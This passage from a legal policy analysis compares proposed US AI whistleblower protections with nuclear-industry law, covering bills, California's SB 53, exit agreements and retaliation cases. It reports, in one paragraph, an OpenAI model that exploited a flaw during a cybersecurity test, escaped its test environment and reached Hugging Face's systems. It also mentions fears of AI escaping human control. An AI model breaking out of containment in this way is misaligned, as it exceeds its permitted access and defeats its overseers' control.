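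The earlier access to court would probably help her more, given how long OSHA usually takes. If the department has not made a final decision by 28 November, she can sue and ask for a jury. A nuclear engineer would have to wait until 1 June of the following year. If she has lost $120,000 in pay by the time she wins, the AI company would owe her $240,000 plus interest.

All this assumes that the law protected her report. A false inspection record at a nuclear plant violates NRC requirements, but a false internal test result at an AI company may not violate any federal law. If it doesn't, she has to rely on the part of the bill that covers dangers.

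### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

S. 1792 protects whistleblowers who report violations of federal law related to AI. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology that is at or beyond the state of the art at the time. In response to the Right to Warn letter, the bill also covers reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. In each case, the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the reported problem exists.

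The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, and judges have interpreted it for decades. A leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit told judges to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The court later held that the law protected her warning about too few patrols on a busy parkway.

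Sayidali and colleagues use a recent incident to show how this standard could protect AI workers. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw, escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider an employee who had seen the risk and warned a government body before the test. It is unclear whether present law would have protected that employee. Under the "substantial and specific danger" standard, the employee would have a good argument for protection, because the warning would have concerned a particular model and a particular, imminent test.

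Courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, but the *Chambers* factors suit some AI warnings much better than others. Some signatories of the 2024 letter feared that future systems might escape human control. The harm would be enormous, but an employer's lawyer would say that it was neither likely nor near, and that nobody could say how it would happen. The standard protects a warning about next week's test better than one about the next decade, so the bill only partly addresses the letter's complaint.

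Gitau and colleagues support the standard but want to delete the words before it, "failure to appropriately respond". They call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and see three problems with it. The worker would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response to it. Nobody knows what counts as an "appropriate" response, and settling that could take years of litigation. An employer could also point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had no protection.

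Their first point is somewhat overstated, because the bill protects people who reasonably believe that a failure has occurred, even if they are wrong. The phrase creates a worse problem with timing. Suppose the engineer discovers a serious danger on Monday, tells her supervisor the same day, and is fired on Tuesday. The company had not yet had a chance to respond when she spoke, so it is unclear what failure she was reporting. She would have a stronger claim if she had waited a month while her managers did nothing. A court could avoid this result by reading the bill generously, but the Fifth Circuit did not read the 1978 nuclear law that way. Deleting the phrase would remove the risk.

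Gitau and colleagues also want S. 1792 to protect reports of violations of state AI laws. Section 211 had little need for such a clause because the federal government regulates almost all nuclear safety. States have written many of the rules on AI, and the bill as it stands would not treat breaking them as a violation.

### The House proposals and the defence bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much broader bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Section 113 of the draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats most of S. 1792, including the AIR21 procedure, the double back pay and the clause on waivers. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and leaves out S.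 1792's passages on dangers and security lapses.

Section 113 of the draft may still protect reports of dangers, because it also covers any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One paragraph protects reports of a substantial and specific danger and doesn't mention the employer's response. The other protects people who refuse an order to break the law. If courts apply these paragraphs to private workers, the draft would be better than S. 1792 on both points. A company would reply that Congress wrote them for government staff. It could cite the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which describes section 113 as protecting reports of violations of "federal AI law" and doesn't mention dangers. Workers shouldn't have to depend on such an obscure cross-reference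 for these protections.

The draft is closer in structure to the nuclear approach than S. 1792 is, because it combines whistleblower protection with safety rules. It would require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and would forbid knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk in the reports they publish with new models. If the falsified test result appeared in such a report, the engineer could report a violation of federal law, much as her nuclear counterpart does. Luskin had wanted S. 1792 to cover companies that ignore their own safety procedures, and cited OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model as an example. The draft would cover many such cases by making it a legal duty for companies to follow their frameworks. However, these safety rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The whistleblower protection in Section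 113 has no expiry date, but if the rules expired, much of the conduct it was meant to help expose would no longer be a violation.

The next version left out the whistleblower section. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. None of the nine sections of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is about whistleblowers. An employee could report a serious incident through its confidential channel, which is open to any member of the public. But the government is required to review only the reports that developers send in (it "may" review the public's), and people who use the channel get no claim against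 an employer who retaliates.

The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to follow their safety frameworks, and S. 1792 would protect anyone who reported a breach of that federal duty. In late August 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee to consider it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

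S. 1792 went to the Senate's labor committee in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, and the amendment was still pending in August. They praise it for covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. As with the 1978 nuclear section, the amendment's supporters hoped to pass a whistleblower law inside a bill about something else.

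### California's law

California passed its own law, SB 53, without waiting for Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It sets safety rules for the largest AI developers and protects some of their employees who report problems. As under Section 211, the worker must show that the report contributed to the employer's retaliation, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Unlike S. 1792, SB 53 also requires companies to tell workers about their rights, either by posting a notice or by writing to them each year.

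SB 53's protection is otherwise much narrower. A worker who reports a danger has to connect it to a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident might well not meet this threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise. SB 53 also protects workers who report that a company has broken the act's own rules, whatever the likely harm.

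The law also limits who may use these protections. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a falsified safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. Until 1992, it was similarly unclear whether nuclear workers who weren't inspectors were protected, but California's statute makes the limit explicit.

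## Whether a nuclear-style law would suit AI companies

The case for copying the nuclear law starts with the argument that often only the people who built an AI model know enough to identify its risks. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, make this argument in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think users could easily get around, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. The people an attack would harm have no way to check those results.

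The government could learn about such a model through mandatory testing, outside audits or incident reports, but Bullock and Arnold saw little chance that the US would soon require them. They also pointed out that Congress already protects workers who report hazards in other industries, such as railways. Nuclear power is a closer match to AI, because a reactor accident could harm people many miles away and nobody outside the plant can see that an inspection record is false.

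*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders. But fraud differs from a safety hazard, so the nuclear record is better evidence. The NRC confirmed nearly one in five of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024.

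### Who would act on a report

A nuclear engineer who finds a false weld record can report it to the NRC, which licenses and inspects reactors. No federal statute requires a licence for an AI model, and no federal agency inspects AI companies in the same way. An AI engineer can write to a member of Congress, a prosecutor, or an agency with a narrower job, such as the SEC if the company has misled investors. California's attorney general can seek a fine if the company has broken SB 53. But if the model is dangerous but legal, whoever receives her report may lack both the expertise to assess it and the power to act. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August 2026.

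One could reasonably conclude that a whistleblower law is premature until Congress creates a regulator. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), Bullock and Arnold propose a smaller step, a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures with procedures for sharing and acting on them. They expect that without one, officials would have no clear chain of command for handling a warning and might ignore it. Ganz and Koch add that the agencies receiving reports need technical AI expertise. They also want deadlines, and cite the European Union's requirement that authorities acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

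Ganz and Koch consider it equally important that an agency has the power to act on what whistleblowers report, and this would be much harder to arrange than a hotline. The NRC discovered the fear among operators at Saint Lucie because it could send a team into the plant. An office with excellent engineers but no right of entry could only have written to the company for its side. Protecting AI workers first would also reverse the order Congress followed for nuclear power, where it required licences for reactors for more than twenty years before it protected the workers.

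The NRC can fine nuclear companies for retaliation, up to about $372,000 per violation per day. For AI companies, Gitau and colleagues would instead let the Labor Department impose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

### Disagreement about what is dangerous

The nuclear engineer can compare the weld with a written specification, but AI workers have few such standards. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the NRC expects reactor designs to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, while the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk lets companies set their own tolerances. She thinks a worker might struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger" because experts disagree so widely about AI risks. She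 cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That proposal probably goes too far, because someone pessimistic enough about AI could justify disclosing almost anything.

She also describes the Differing Professional Opinions process, which the NRC uses for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with the agency on a safety question can put the case to three reviewers, ideally technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI. An AI reporting office could use one too, since OSHA investigators and judges aren't trained to decide whether a test result is alarming.

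### Exit agreements and trade secrets

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI was requiring departing employees to sign an exit agreement or lose equity they had already earned. The agreement would have barred them from criticising the company for life, even on the basis of public facts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The publicity led OpenAI to apologise and promise to drop the terms, but other companies could still try the same thing.

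The NRC's ban on contract terms that discourage safety reports is a good model for an AI law. Trade secrets are a harder problem. Since 2016 a federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends the government secret test results about a dangerous but legal model doesn't have this immunity. Her employer might sue her over the disclosure even if a whistleblower law stopped it from firing her. Ganz and Koch would extend immunity to every disclosure that the whistleblower law protects.

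Companies reasonably worry that a whistleblower law could protect too many disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a competitor's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. The Institute suggests that lawmakers could protect reports about dangers only when the reports go to a designated, secure government office.

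Nuclear workers have long faced similar limits. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, and also "safeguards information", such as the details of a plant's guards and alarms, which isn't classified but could help an attacker. A worker who finds a gap in a plant's defences may not publish it, but can take it to NRC staff who have authority to see it. People can therefore blow the whistle on secret matters as long as someone in government may hear the secret and has the job of dealing with it, but few officials have that job for AI.

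Supporters of AI whistleblower law disagree about whether it should ever protect people who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, unless the information is classified. Ganz and Koch, who helped write that proposal, advise against protecting public disclosures in their own guide, published the same month, saying it would be unprecedented in the US. But the law for federal employees has already protected one such disclosure, Teresa Chambers's warning to a newspaper.

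### Evaluators, visa holders and safety staff

AI companies depend partly on researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who often test a model before release under an unpaid partnership. Such a researcher might discover that the company has published only its good results. Gitau and colleagues point out that S. 1792 would not protect her from retaliation by the company, because she is neither its employee nor its contractor. They propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

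That would help, but the usual remedies don't suit her. The company can't fire or reinstate her, though it can cut off her access to its models. A "safe harbor" for outside researchers would be closer to what she needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses this remedy and notes that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so outside researchers risk bans or lawsuits. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor that would protect them from both.

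Visa holders have employee status, but they have little time to pursue a complaint if they lose their jobs. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to sixty days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under S. 1792, OSHA would have sixty days to investigate a complaint, and its investigations often take much longer. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let such workers stay and work for up to two years if they make a credible showing of retaliation, with renewals while the complaint is pending. If workers had to wait for a final ruling to get this protection, they might have to leave the country before winning reinstatement.

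Ganz and Koch also worry about safety researchers whose job is to find problems. An employer could argue that researchers who report a problem are only doing their job and so are not whistleblowers. Nuclear law helps here because the Ninth Circuit rejected much the same argument about quality inspectors in Robert Mackowiak's case. A court could apply the same reasoning to people who test AI models, but Congress could make that argument unnecessary by stating in the statute that they are protected.

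The nuclear law's back pay would often be too small for AI workers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes equity a worker has yet to earn. If it doesn't, a year's back pay under a copy of Section 211 would be roughly $240,000 to $312,000. S. 1792 would double this to between $480,000 and $624,000, which is about what the engineer lost over the year. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to mention equity expressly.

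### The alternatives to the nuclear model

Governor Newsom commissioned the California report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues based its whistleblower section on the 1989 law for federal employees, using it to discuss who should have protection and for which disclosures. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting disclosures about risky conduct that breaks no law, such as a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

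In their comments on the draft, Bullock and Arnold warned against protecting such reports only when the company had broken its own policy, because this would reward companies for having weak policies. They recommended the federal employees' danger standard instead, since it depends on how serious and likely the harm is. For AI, this is the best reason to prefer the federal employees' law to Section 211. But Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement, the part of the nuclear law that has worked worst.

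Sayidali and colleagues look to financial law. They argue that a whistleblower law succeeds when it targets the particular ways an industry silences its insiders, and that financial law has come to do this through a series of reforms. The SEC bans contracts that impede reports to it, even if they haven't silenced anyone. It also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Bullock and Arnold, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each.

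Rewards like these depend on a regulator even more than Section 211 does, because whistleblowers get a share of a penalty only after someone imposes it. *Filling the A.I. Gap* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that financial whistleblower law fails people who report AI practices that are unsafe but legal. The penalties also have to be large. Thirty percent of the NRC's maximum fine for one day's violation is about $112,000, a fifth of the Anthropic engineer's yearly pay.

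*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) makes the fullest empirical argument for rewards in AI. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. One of the whistleblowers, Arnold Gundersen, received death threats after reporting on the company Nuclear Energy Services. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, recording details from interviews and press reports. Where they couldn't establish a fact for every case, they gave a range.

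Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers. At least 87 percent had moral motives, and 27 percent had financial ones, though only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards anyway, relying mainly on experiments, economic theory and the SEC's record. They suggest paying more than 30 percent unless the penalties are very high, because AI workers may give up well-paid careers. They also want an AI whistleblower office to accept anonymous tips and have enough staff to sort them. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 people.

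They found that half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, which supports Congress's decision in 1992 to protect internal complaints. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report, almost as many as feared retaliation, and a law against retaliation does not address that doubt.

The sample is small, however, and consists of famous people whose reports had some effect. All of them spoke up despite their fears. Beri and Baker looked for evidence about colleagues who had kept quiet, but their data can't show how many people stay silent or whether better protection would change that.

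### Three AI disputes under the nuclear rules

California law already gives AI workers much of the protection that a federal copy of Section 211 would. It protects employees who report violations of any law to the government or inside the company, and it uses the same two burdens of proof as Section 211. Since 2024 it has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, which Section 211 does not do.

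OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he wouldn't sign an agreement, not because he had made a safety report, so he would have needed the NRC's rule on contracts rather than the statute. A similar rule for AI would have clearly improved his position in 2024 by making the agreement unlawful insofar as it discouraged reports to the company or a regulator. But it would not have secured his right to criticise OpenAI in public, which he refused to give up.

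In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove. Section 211's burdens of proof would help her, because the timing suggests that her objections played some part, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If she worked in California and reported a violation of law, she already has this advantage. If she reported only a danger, a literal copy of Section 211 wouldn't help her either. If OpenAI has strong evidence of her misconduct, it should win under any of these laws.

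Devin Kim, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says it fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief its leaders on AI safety. He sued under California law in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His complaint says he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. His lawyers may have chosen those words because California law protects reports of illegality. He would have the same difficulty linking his warnings to illegality under a copy of Section 211, since he was warning mainly about future violations and SB 53 was not yet in force.

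S. 1792 would suit Kim's case better. He alleges that his supervisor rejected the safety measures he asked for, which fits the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately to a danger. He would still have to show that he had warned of a specific danger, not just of general neglect of safety.

Kim would also have had to act much faster than he did, since he sued about nine months after his dismissal. The deadline for a complaint to the Labor Department would have passed by the end of March 2026 under Section 211, and by the end of December 2025 under S. 1792. Ganz and Koch recommend allowing workers at least three years, which would have given him more than two years after the date he sued.
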